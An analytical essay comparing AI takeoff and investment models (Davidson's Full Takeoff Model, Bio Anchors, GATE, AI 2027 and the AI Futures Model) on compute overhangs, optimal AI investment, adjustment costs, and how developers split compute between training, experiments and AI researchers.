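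A short takeoff leaves little time to study advanced AI or to agree on rules for it. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes how making training runs as large as possible beforehand could, counterintuitively, lengthen takeoff. Developers would then have no room left for a sudden increase once AI becomes very capable. Davidson doesn't recommend this, because larger runs could also cause an early wake-up and bring advanced AI forward by many years.

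OpenAI's Sam Altman has defended a similar idea. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) quotes him. Altman thinks that takeoff is likely to be slower if AGI (AI that can do roughly everything people can) comes soon, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less compute that developers could quickly add to training. Hadshar and Lintz make the best case they can for this view without fully accepting it. They argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, since researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to dangers they can see. Reaching takeoff sooner could then make sense if takeoff lasted longer as a result.

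The formula implies that using up room before takeoff at best lengthens takeoff by as much time as it takes away from preparation. Suppose s is 0.4, the gap is four OOMs, and developers use up one OOM of room before takeoff instead of during it. Takeoff then begins 2.5 years earlier and lasts ten years instead of 7.5. Full automation still comes on the same date, so the world has 2.5 fewer years to prepare before takeoff.

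In practice, scaling early is probably a worse trade, because larger runs would attract investors and produce AI that speeds up research. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post guesses that a pause adds six months now but removes three months during takeoff. At that rate, scaling early would make sense only if a month during takeoff were worth more than two months now.

Short timelines don't necessarily make takeoff slower, because the effect depends on why AGI comes soon. Takeoff would be longer if developers had used up their room to scale up early, but in Davidson's simulations it is faster if AGI comes soon because AI is easy to build. Another commenter objects that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can choose to hurry but can't choose a slow takeoff.

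Scaling early also works only if training runs grow faster than the supply of chips. In 2026, the opposite seems to have happened.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post on LessWrong, reaches the opposite conclusion to Altman's about investment. In this model, AI progress draws on fixed reserves of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and takeoff starts once the total used reaches 36 OOMs. If developers have used more of the investment reserve by then, they must have used less of the others. That leaves more easy software improvements, which AI researchers can find very quickly.

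Larger training runs also need more chips, which can afterwards run more copies of an AI researcher. The author assumes that 100 times more investment allows ten times as many copies, which do about three times as much research. When developers use up the investment reserve three times faster before takeoff, the maximum speed of progress rises from 24 to 52 OOMs a year. Without the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28.

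The same reasoning explains the warning about pauses. If a pause stops software research, more software improvements are left for AI to find during takeoff. But a pause that stopped only larger training runs should leave fewer in this model, because software research would continue.

The author stresses that these speeds are illustrations. The author arbitrarily makes progress on the reserves 100 times faster when takeoff begins, so the explosion is an assumption of the model, not a result. The post also uses "takeoff" for the period after AI has automated something like 90% of cognitive work. Scaling early could therefore lengthen Davidson's takeoff and still make progress faster near its end. The author found that faster investment growth also raised the maximum speed in the Full Takeoff Model, but didn't think this was enough to confirm the argument.

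A commenter on the backfire post objects that the investment reserve grows with the supply of AI chips rather than staying fixed. If takeoff comes later, developers will have more chips to move into training, which strengthens the case for scaling early. The author also concedes that the model may greatly overstate the effect of running more copies, partly because developers increasingly let AI use more compute per answer, which leaves less compute for running copies.

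A growing supply of chips also increases how much training runs can scale up after a pause. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years while the stock of chips triples every year. When the cap ends, developers have room to scale up by almost one order of magnitude more than they could before it began.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for what happens after a pause. Developers might catch up to where they would have been without it, making very fast progress for a while. Or they might continue at their old pace, so that a pause that stopped progress for two years would delay everything after it by two years. AI Impacts expects something in between but doesn't know where. One clue is how good a model with GPT-4's training compute would have been in 2018. If it would have been almost as good as GPT-4, compute was the main thing missing,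 and developers could catch up quickly after a pause. If it would have been much worse, they would also need to do the research they had missed.

The extra room can cause a jump only if governments lift the cap suddenly or someone evades it. If governments raised the cap a little each year, training runs could grow no faster than the cap.

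## Models without a trigger: spending trends and optimal investment

A takeoff model need not include a moment when investors suddenly change their minds. The modeller can instead extend the past trend in spending, as Ajeya Cotra did in Bio Anchors in 2020, or calculate how much investors should spend given what AI will be worth to them, as Epoch AI did in GATE in 2025. The two methods give very different amounts of investment.

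### Spending that follows a trend

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US output. After that it grows at 3% a year, along with the economy:

> spending in year t = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025) / 2.5), or 1% of US output if that is smaller

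The 1% cap comes from a comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government could spend about 0.75% of output a year for four years. Cotra expected AI to be more valuable than either, so she raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's output in total. She also assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% of a year's output for that run.

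The only abrupt change on this path is a slowdown when spending reaches the cap and its growth falls from 32% to 3% a year. If US output was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows at 3% a year, this happens in about 2047. Advances in AI capabilities along the way do not lead investors to spend more.

The date of the slowdown depends heavily on the doubling time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those from a forecasting tournament, where the median forecast implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Actual spending on training has grown about 2.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months, according to the estimate in the 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model. The table starts each path from $1 billion in 2025.

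| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Spending reaches 1% of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 years (tournament) | 9% | about 2130 |
| 2.5 years (Bio Anchors) | 32% | about 2047 |
| 2 years (some versions of the calculation) | 41% | about 2042 |
| 9 months (recent trend) | 160% | about 2031 |

Both forecasts were much too slow, at least for these years. A trend model can't explain why spending sped up, and its user can only fit a new trend line afterwards.

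*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly objects that Cotra devoted most of her time to how much compute transformative AI needs and relatively little to spending. She gave only a single best guess for spending, so her final range of dates doesn't reflect her uncertainty about it. Epoch AI handles this better in its projections of how many AI models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2030. It includes conservative and aggressive scenarios for investment in the largest training run, based on past variation, current spending and possible bottlenecks.

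Bio Anchors also has no separate figure for the world's chips. If worldwide spending on compute grew at an instantaneous rate of 20% a year, as Davidson assumed, Cotra's spending path (28%) would raise the training share by only 8% a year, so the share would take almost 30 years to grow tenfold. Once training spending reached its cap, the share would fall, because spending on the largest run would grow more slowly than worldwide spending on compute.

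### How GATE chooses investment

In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker runs the whole world economy. Economists call this figure a social planner. As *GATE* (2025), the paper on the model, explains, the planner decides at every moment how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into AI and other investments:

> consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ world output

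The planner's aim is to give the average household as much wellbeing as possible over all future years:

> maximise the sum over time of e^(−(β − n) × t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth. The discount rate β, 5% a year by default, makes wellbeing count for less the later it comes. The parameter η controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth a little over a third as much to a household whose consumption has doubled. This reduces investment, because investing in AI takes money from people today and gives it to much richer people later.

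Chips and algorithms together provide effective compute, which the planner divides between training and inference:

> compute for training + compute for inference ≤ effective compute

In GATE, all the training compute goes into a single run that never stops. This is unrealistic, but it matters little for the totals, because compute grows so fast that most of it is always recent. It does change how a sudden shift of compute into training affects the largest run. In the Full Takeoff Model, a tenfold jump in the training share would make that run ten times bigger. In GATE, the planner can move compute into training overnight, but this only makes the run grow faster from then on.

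The size of the training run determines which tasks AI can do. In the default settings described by Epoch AI, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them at 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a figure based on Bio Anchors. Automation resumes at about 10^30.5, and each OOM after that adds about 15% of tasks. Five OOMs more inference on a task can make up for 2.5 OOMs of missing training, so a run of about 10^28 can reach the 10^30.5 level, but the newly automated tasks then take a lot of compute to run.

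The rest of the inference compute runs "digital workers", which do the automated tasks alongside humans. They raise output, though tasks that only humans can do limit the increase. The planner can invest part of the extra output in more chips and research, which lets AI automate more tasks and raise output further.

The model thus determines the split between training and inference instead of taking it as an input. The planner favours training when automating another task is worth more than adding workers to tasks already automated. The one sudden shift comes when AI can do every task. Training then falls to zero, because GATE has no tasks beyond those that humans can do. This shift is not a credible forecast, and Epoch AI warns that the model probably predicts poorly around this point and afterwards.

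GATE doesn't separate out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Greenblatt criticises this omission because he thinks experiments use more compute than either training or useful inference. So the model can't represent a developer cancelling experiments to make room for a large run.

### What it costs to build chips quickly

If chips were always equally cheap to make, the planner could buy an enormous number on the first day. GATE prevents this with adjustment costs, which make each chip more expensive the faster the total stock grows:

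> total cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × i × H / Q)^χ − 1)

Q is the existing stock of compute, H is how much compute a dollar of hardware provides, and i is what the new chips would cost if nobody were in a hurry. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise, and a is a timescale in years. The formula is easier to read with r = i × H / Q, the new chips per year as a fraction of the stock. Dividing the total cost by i then shows how many times the normal price the planner pays:

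> cost multiple = ((1 + a × r)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × r)

By default, χ is 4 and a is two years, roughly the time from starting construction of a chip factory to starting production. Epoch AI considers exponents from 3 to 5 and timescales from one to four years. The cost multiples vary enormously across these ranges:

| New chips per year, as a share of the stock | Mildest costs (χ = 3, a = 1) | Default (χ = 4, a = 2) | Steepest costs (χ = 5, a = 4) |
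|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 200% | 4.3 | 39 | 1,476 |

Chips in GATE wear out at 30% a year, so the second row shows what it costs merely to keep the stock from shrinking.

The default looks too steep for recent years. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If chips wear out at 30% a year, that growth requires new chips at a rate of 140% of the stock a year, and under the default they would cost about 18 times the normal price. The price of renting AI chips rose by only about 30% in early 2026. This difference may be partly because chipmakers were still switching production lines from other products to AI chips.

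Adjustment costs are milder for ordinary capital than for chips, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year. According to Epoch AI's documentation, an investor who spends the value of the entire existing stock in one year loses about 70% of the money to adjustment costs at these values. The formula gives a loss of 27%, so the documentation's figure seems to be the share kept rather than the share lost. For chips at the default settings, the loss would be 63%.

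Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, wanted a better justification for its formulas, especially the one for capital adjustment costs. That seems fair, since the model's results depend heavily on them.

These costs apply only to expanding the stock, not to raising the investment budget suddenly or moving existing compute from inference to training. In GATE, the share of output spent on compute and the fraction of compute used for training can therefore both jump, but the number of chips can't.

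### A quarter of world output

The investment budget does jump on the first day of the simulation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, reports that the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give the optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 25 times what the world was spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

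Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point a year sooner would be worth tens of trillions of dollars, so the planner gives up a lot of consumption to invest in AI. Most of this investment comes long before AI produces much of value.

Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's estimate of optimal investment in 2025. They first added an "R&D wedge", which lowers the returns on research because companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The estimate barely changed, probably because the wedge doesn't lower the returns on chips, which are a large part of the spending.

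Uncertainty made a bigger difference. With the wedge still in place, they assumed investors faced a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would eventually automate everything. Investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still more than $16 trillion a year.

GATE's uncertainty option adds something like a wake-up. The two possible futures look identical until AI reaches 30% automation, so investors can't tell them apart before then. When AI passes 30%, they suddenly become certain that full automation is possible and can raise investment at once. But unlike Davidson's investors, they have already been spending huge sums on the chance of full automation.

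When there are more than two possible limits on automation, investors learn about the limit in several steps. Suppose they give a 50% chance to a limit of 50% automation, 30% to a limit of 80%, and 20% to full automation. In the paper, investors who see AI pass the first limit rescale the other two chances to 60% and 40%, as the rules of probability require. In the documentation, Epoch AI divides the lost 50% equally, which gives 55% and 45% and makes investors slightly too optimistic.

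Epoch AI doesn't present the default run as a forecast. Its announcement describes the initial 20% as unrealistic, and Potlogea and Ho consider the run's 23% growth in the world economy in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general pattern of automation, and warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best path. The planner also starts in 2025 without being bound by what investors spent the year before.

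Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why real investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may fear future regulation or taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap enough for physical work, or follow each other. Investors may also know something important that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they would weigh this against the harm AI might do.

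This seems to me to be weak evidence about how much investment is optimal. When the optimal investment in a model is 25 times actual spending, and its authors can't explain the difference, the model is at least as likely to be wrong as the investors.

### How friction turns a jump into a climb

A much simpler problem shows why adjustment costs matter for the shape of a shift. It is only an illustration, and GATE uses different equations. Suppose a planner wants to move a share x to a target x*, and dislikes both being away from the target and moving quickly:

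> minimise the sum over time of (x* − x)² + κ × (dx/dt)²

The constant κ says how costly it is to move. The best path satisfies κ × d²x/dt² = x − x*, and the solution that settles at the target is:

> x(t) = x* − (x* − x(0)) × e^(−t / √κ)

The distance to the target shrinks at the rate 1/√κ. With κ = 4, that is 50% a year, and with κ = 0.25 it is 200%. As κ approaches zero, the climb becomes a jump. Here is the share, in per cent, for a planner who starts at 1% and wants to reach 10%:

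| Years after the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 16 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| κ = 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| κ = 0.25 | 1 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| κ close to 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All four planners want the same thing and learn about it at the same time, so they differ only in the cost of adjusting. A gradual rise in the data therefore doesn't mean that investors changed their minds gradually.

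In these paths, the share rises fastest right after the news and then slows down, whereas in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model it grows at a constant percentage rate until it hits the ceiling. A constant percentage rate makes more sense if the cost depends on growth relative to current size, as it does for chips in GATE.

The right value of κ depends on which share is changing. It is small when a company reassigns its own chips, and much larger for the share of world output that goes into compute, if raising that share requires building factories.

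### Moving before the capability arrives

Now suppose the planner learns in year 0 that AI will make a major advance in year 4, and that the best share will then rise from 1% to 10%. The table compares three planners. The first looks ahead and has κ = 4. The second also has κ = 4 but reacts only once the advance has happened. The third looks ahead and can change the share at no cost.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
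|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | 1 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Doesn't look ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Looks ahead and moves for free | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first planner begins the increase when the news arrives, four years before AI can do anything new, and has completed almost half of it by the time of the advance. A rule like Davidson's, which ties investors' reaction to what AI can already do, would describe such forward-looking investors poorly.

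The third planner is an exception, because someone who can move chips instantly and cheaply loses nothing by waiting. But this result depends on the advance coming in year 4 whatever the planner does. In takeoff models, larger training runs make AI more capable, so a developer who waits also delays the advance. The example therefore doesn't justify a flat training share until wake-up, even though developers can move existing chips fairly quickly.

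A share that stays flat until the event therefore needs some other explanation. Investors might be short-sighted, might not have believed the news, or might have believed it but been unable to raise the money. Davidson's wake-up, when people "grasp" AI's potential, fits the first two explanations best.

The third could produce a steady climb without any trigger. A developer that can only reinvest its revenue will triple its training budget each year if revenue triples each year, even if it wants to spend 100 times more. Spending since 2023 looks a bit like this, with steady growth after an early jump, although outside investors have paid for much of it.

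Davidson conceded that the Full Takeoff Model leaves out companies' profit incentives, and mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model that would include them. GATE only partly fills this gap, because it derives investment from the benefits to everyone, and a company can collect only some of those benefits.

### Objections to the perfect planner

According to Golub, a market would make the same choices as the planner if markets were sufficiently complete and research had no side effects on other people. Neither condition holds for AI. In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) list several ways in which real investors differ from the planner.

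People save for their own lives, so someone who expects AI to make everyone rich may decide to spend more now, because there will be plenty later. GATE includes some of this effect through η. With the default settings, if consumption grew at 20% a year, a household would want a return of about 5% + 1.45 × 20% = 34% a year before it saved any more. Benzell thinks the effect could be even stronger in reality, so news of rapid AI progress might reduce the money available for new chips. That would counteract the early investment that GATE predicts.

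The planner also puts all training compute into a single run, whereas rival companies each train their own models and repeat much of the same work. Benzell would divide GATE's training figures by five to account for five leading developers. He admits that this might delay progress by only about a year, because compute grows so fast. The adjustment matters more for the training share, which counts only the largest run. If five equal developers together used 20% of the world's compute for training, the training share would be 4%.

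It's unclear whether real companies invest too much or too little. A company that develops a useful general technology usually captures only part of its value, which discourages investment. But a race for a dominant position encourages investment, because the winner may take most of the market. Fradkin guesses that the first effect is larger. Golub points out that companies in such a race might overinvest in the short run to secure later monopoly profits. Golub adds that companies may not be doing too little AI research from society's point of view in any case, since they don't pay for the risks they impose on others.

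Benzell and Fradkin also found that GATE's online version hardly allows a future without rapid growth. Even with the most pessimistic value for the compute needed for full automation, the world economy was growing by 10% a year by 2030. A user who thinks investors are right to hold back because AI may never automate most work can lower the maximum level of automation, but the model's investors then know the true limit, or at least consider it possible, from the first day. GATE has no setting in which all investors are too pessimistic and later learn they were wrong, as in Davidson's wake-up.

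## Shifts inside an AI developer between products, training and research

Once its AI can do research, a developer may move compute from customers and training runs to running AI researchers and their experiments. This could speed up AI progress even as training's share of compute falls, because the extra progress comes from better algorithms.

### The split in the AI 2027 forecast

In the AI 2027 scenario, a leading developer automates its own research during 2027. The table gives Dean's estimates of how that developer would divide its compute before and after, in per cent.

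| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The split starts to change quickly in early 2027, when the scenario's AI becomes better at coding than any human. Dean calls these shares a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

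In this forecast, the developer's compute grows from an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 15 million in late 2027. The compute that serves customers therefore grows from 1.1 million to about 2 million, even though its share falls by half. Compute for experiments grows 22-fold, almost entirely from new chips. If the developer's total had stayed at 4 million, the same change in shares would have cut customers' compute to about 500,000.

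Dean also expects the developer to hold a growing share of the world's AI compute, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027. Multiplying this by the fraction used for training gives the portion of the world's AI chips that are busy with the developer's training runs at any one time:

| Period | Developer's share of world AI compute | Fraction used for training | World AI compute in its training runs |
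|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

The share of the developer's compute used for training peaks just before the developer automates its research and then falls, even though the developer keeps gaining chips. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, the training share never falls.

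The first column has been fairly accurate so far. Dean's 9% share of a projected 18 million H100-equivalents comes to 1.6 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI.

Running the AI researchers never takes more than 6% of the developer's compute. This is about 1% of the world's AI compute, far below the 20% that Davidson's model allows for AI software research. Dean thinks a larger share would give the developer plenty of research labour but too little compute to test its ideas. The number of copies still doubles during 2027, from 300,000 to 600,000, and each copy runs almost twice as fast, because the developer gets more chips and its models become smaller.

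### Fixed shares in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the AI Futures Model, a more detailed simulation that the group behind AI 2027 built later. The model forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a developer's coding and how quickly superintelligence would follow. It takes the developer's compute over time as an input and, according to a summary in the comments, divides it in fixed percentages between training, experiments and running automated coders.

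When AI takes over coding, the model therefore changes how useful the developer's chips are rather than moving them between uses. Research speed depends on how many experiments the developer can complete and on its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Completing an experiment takes both coding and compute. Once AI has made coding abundant, more of it adds little, and compute for experiments limits progress. Nobody knows how tight this limit is, and the modellers' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

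With unlimited coding labour, the number of experiments in the model grows as experiment compute to the power of 0.65. Dean's increase in the share of compute for experiments, from 6% to 35%, would then let the developer complete about three times as many (5.8^0.65 = 3.1), a gain that a model with a fixed split leaves out.

One commenter asked why the modellers hadn't assumed that developers divide their compute optimally. One modeller replied that it was unclear what "optimal" should mean, and that the assumption might make the model harder to solve. If a developer wants the most effective compute in its best model at the end of the year, it should use every chip for experiments at first and then switch them all to training, because better algorithms help only later training.

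Suppose a developer must finish a training run by the end of each year and uses all its chips for experiments until the run starts. The experiments improve algorithms at an instantaneous rate of 200% a year, and the run uses the algorithms available when it starts. If it starts after a fraction t of the year, its effective compute is proportional to e^(2t) × (1 − t), which is largest at t = 0.5. The training share of this developer's compute would therefore jump from zero to 100% in the middle of every year. The modeller thought such deadlines unnatural, and real developers run experiments and training side by side.

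The modeller also suggested a simpler check, which is to count how many extra chips the experiments would need to keep research going at the same speed if the automated coders lost one chip. If the split is optimal, the answer is exactly one, and a higher number means the coders have too few chips. The modeller expected the AI Futures Model to fail this test.

### Why better AI workers may not need a larger share

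The same test gives the best split in a simple model of research. Suppose research output depends on compute for experiments, E, and the amount of work done by AI workers, A:

> research output = E^a × A^b

The developer gives AI workers a fraction x of its research compute and experiments the rest. If each unit of compute does e units of AI work, output is:

> (1 − x)^a × x^b × e^b

The efficiency of the workers, e, appears only in the last factor, which is the same for every split. So it can't affect which split is best. An extra chip is worth the same in both uses when a / (1 − x) = b / x, which gives:

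> x = b / (a + b)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, AI workers should always get 25% of research compute. If they become ten times as efficient, research output rises by 58%, but the developer has no reason to change their share. Each chip running AI workers does more work, but additional work is worth less because there is more of it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

Choosing the wrong split also reduces output only slightly. Giving AI workers 10% of compute instead of the optimal 25% still produces 93% of the best possible output, and giving them 50% produces 90%. If research works roughly like this, the fixed percentages in the AI Futures Model are a fairly harmless simplification.

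In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version of this rule. If a developer minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles output, each input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which output would rise if that input grew by 1%. A developer's actual split of spending then shows how useful its managers think each input is.

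### When the best split changes quickly

The simple model can still produce a sharp shift if AI workers are useless below some level of ability. If an AI makes a serious mistake in every experiment, the best share of compute to give it is zero, however little it costs to run. Once it becomes good enough, that share jumps to 25%.

Human researchers make this transition smoother. Suppose humans and AI workers can do the same tasks, so their work simply adds up. AI workers get no compute until their efficiency reaches some level e₀, where the first chip becomes more useful for running a worker than for experiments. Above that level, the best share is:

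> x = b / (a + b) × (1 − e₀ / e)

The workers should get half of their eventual share when they are twice as efficient as e₀, and 90% of it when they are ten times as efficient. If their efficiency triples every year, the share rises quickly but continuously, from zero to 17% in the first year and to 22% by the end of the second.

A sharp shift can also happen if AI work can easily replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, a developer that minimises its costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The simple model has σ = 1. For other values, if AI workers become e times as efficient, the ratio of compute for AI workers to compute for experiments is multiplied by e^(σ − 1). The table shows how the best share of research compute for AI workers changes as they become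 more efficient, starting from 10%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Now | Workers 10 times as efficient | Workers 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.87 | 10% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2.58 (easy substitution) | 10% | 81% | 99% |

As AI workers improve, they come to use most of the research compute if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, they use less of it, because a few chips can do all the work the experiments require.

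Dean's forecast seems to contain both kinds of change. AI researchers get 20% of the combined compute for experiments and AI researchers in 2024, and 40% in 2026, as they become good enough to be worth running. By late 2027 they are far better, but their share has fallen to 15%. No fixed values of a and b can produce this rise and fall, but it makes sense if AI researchers first pass a threshold of usefulness and then run short of experiments.

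### Estimates of how easily research work replaces experiments

The two values in the table that differ most both come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on headcounts, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time, and they asked how far the companies responded by using more compute per researcher.

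The first version of the analysis counts all research compute equally. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is 2.58, which means the companies can easily replace one with the other.

The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each FLOP became cheaper. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

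The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, clever researchers can make progress with little compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists three ways around a compute bottleneck: extrapolating better from small experiments, running experiments that use less compute, and doing research that needs fewer experiments. But it also points out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and fairly small ones when they don't. Researchers who tested it only at small scale could have underestimated it.

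The data are too limited to settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the figures for research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, because the method uses only relative changes. But if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed.

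The AI Futures Model uses a value between these two. Its median setting corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87 between coding labour and experiment compute, after separate adjustments for diminishing returns to each. One of its authors thinks that a developer with vast amounts of AI labour would move to kinds of research that need less compute, a shift the model leaves out. Partly for this reason, the author puts the probability of going from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year at 30%, rather than the model's 26%.

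The same debate often involves a different elasticity, which measures how easily one research task can replace another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a value of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This elasticity matters when AI can do some tasks but not others. It can't be used to judge whether AI workers can replace experiments, because Tadepalli's model includes no compute for experiments. Tadepalli leaves the best division of compute to future research.

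Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. They suggest that developers randomly assign extra staff or compute to some research teams and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How developers divide their compute now

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to inference. The final training runs of released models accounted for only about $500 million of the total.

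Denain and Wu compared this with two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before listing on the stock exchange:

| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Portion spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

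These are portions of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments often leave chips waiting, so their portion of the actual calculations is probably somewhat lower.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI doesn't fit well with the starting point of Dean's forecast. Dean puts 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute into training runs and only 25% into data generation, experiments and research automation combined. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took 7% of all compute spending and other research and development took 64%. The 64% is about the same as the share Dean expects for data generation, experiments and research automation in late 2027 (63%), after AI has taken over research.

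Part of the difference arises because Dean counts attempts to train unreleased models as training runs, while Epoch AI counts them as other research and development. But if experiments already get most of a developer's compute, their share can grow much less later. Dean's sixfold increase would be impossible for a developer that starts at 30%.

The latest figures suggest a small shift in the other direction. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to grow to about $9 billion in 2025, and press reports put its total spending on cloud compute that year at $16 billion. If both are right, research and development spending almost doubled but fell from 71% of compute spending to 56%, because spending on serving customers grew faster.

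Within research, however, the share of compute used to run AI workers is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, in which the company reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That is an instantaneous rate of 920% a year, twice the fastest growth that Davidson thought conceivable for the training share. Because a share can't exceed 100%, this one must have started below 1%, and it may still be small. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on its level at any developer and assume that it remains low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

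Such fast growth from almost nothing is to be expected when AI workers have just become useful. It can't show whether they substitute easily for experiments, because their share rises at first either way. Later years would be more informative. If the share levels off or falls while AI workers keep improving, the elasticity of substitution is probably at or below 1.

### What faster research is worth

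Moving more compute into research speeds it up, but may not make the acceleration self-sustaining. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed supply of chips only if the number of research tasks AI can do and the work it does with each unit of compute both grow fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability.

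Neither condition depends on the amount of compute. If a developer tripled the compute that runs its AI researchers, progress would be faster for a while, but a process that was going to slow down would still slow down. Tadepalli's model holds compute fixed and leaves out training and experiments, so this result covers only the compute for running AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raised research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that a one-point increase has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched, and they think this effect is growing.

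They also equate this effect with the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number they put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15%, a developer would have to spend at least half of its research budget, including salaries, on running AI. If the number is 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't be quite enough. Today's 9% would require a share of 30% or more, which conflicts with their assumption that the share is still low. The most likely source of the conflict is the range from 0.15 to 0.3, which comes from a 2023 study of much older models.

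A developer couldn't start an explosion just by raising this share, either. The formula assumes that companies spend more on AI workers because the workers contribute more.

### What it costs to leave customers waiting

OpenAI had revenue of about $4 billion in 2024, according to Dean, or about $2 for every dollar it spent on inference. Moving half of its inference compute into research would have increased its research and development compute by 20%. With the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65, that would allow at most 13% more experiments. If revenue had fallen in proportion to inference compute, OpenAI would have lost $2 billion a year in revenue to gain $1 billion worth of research compute.

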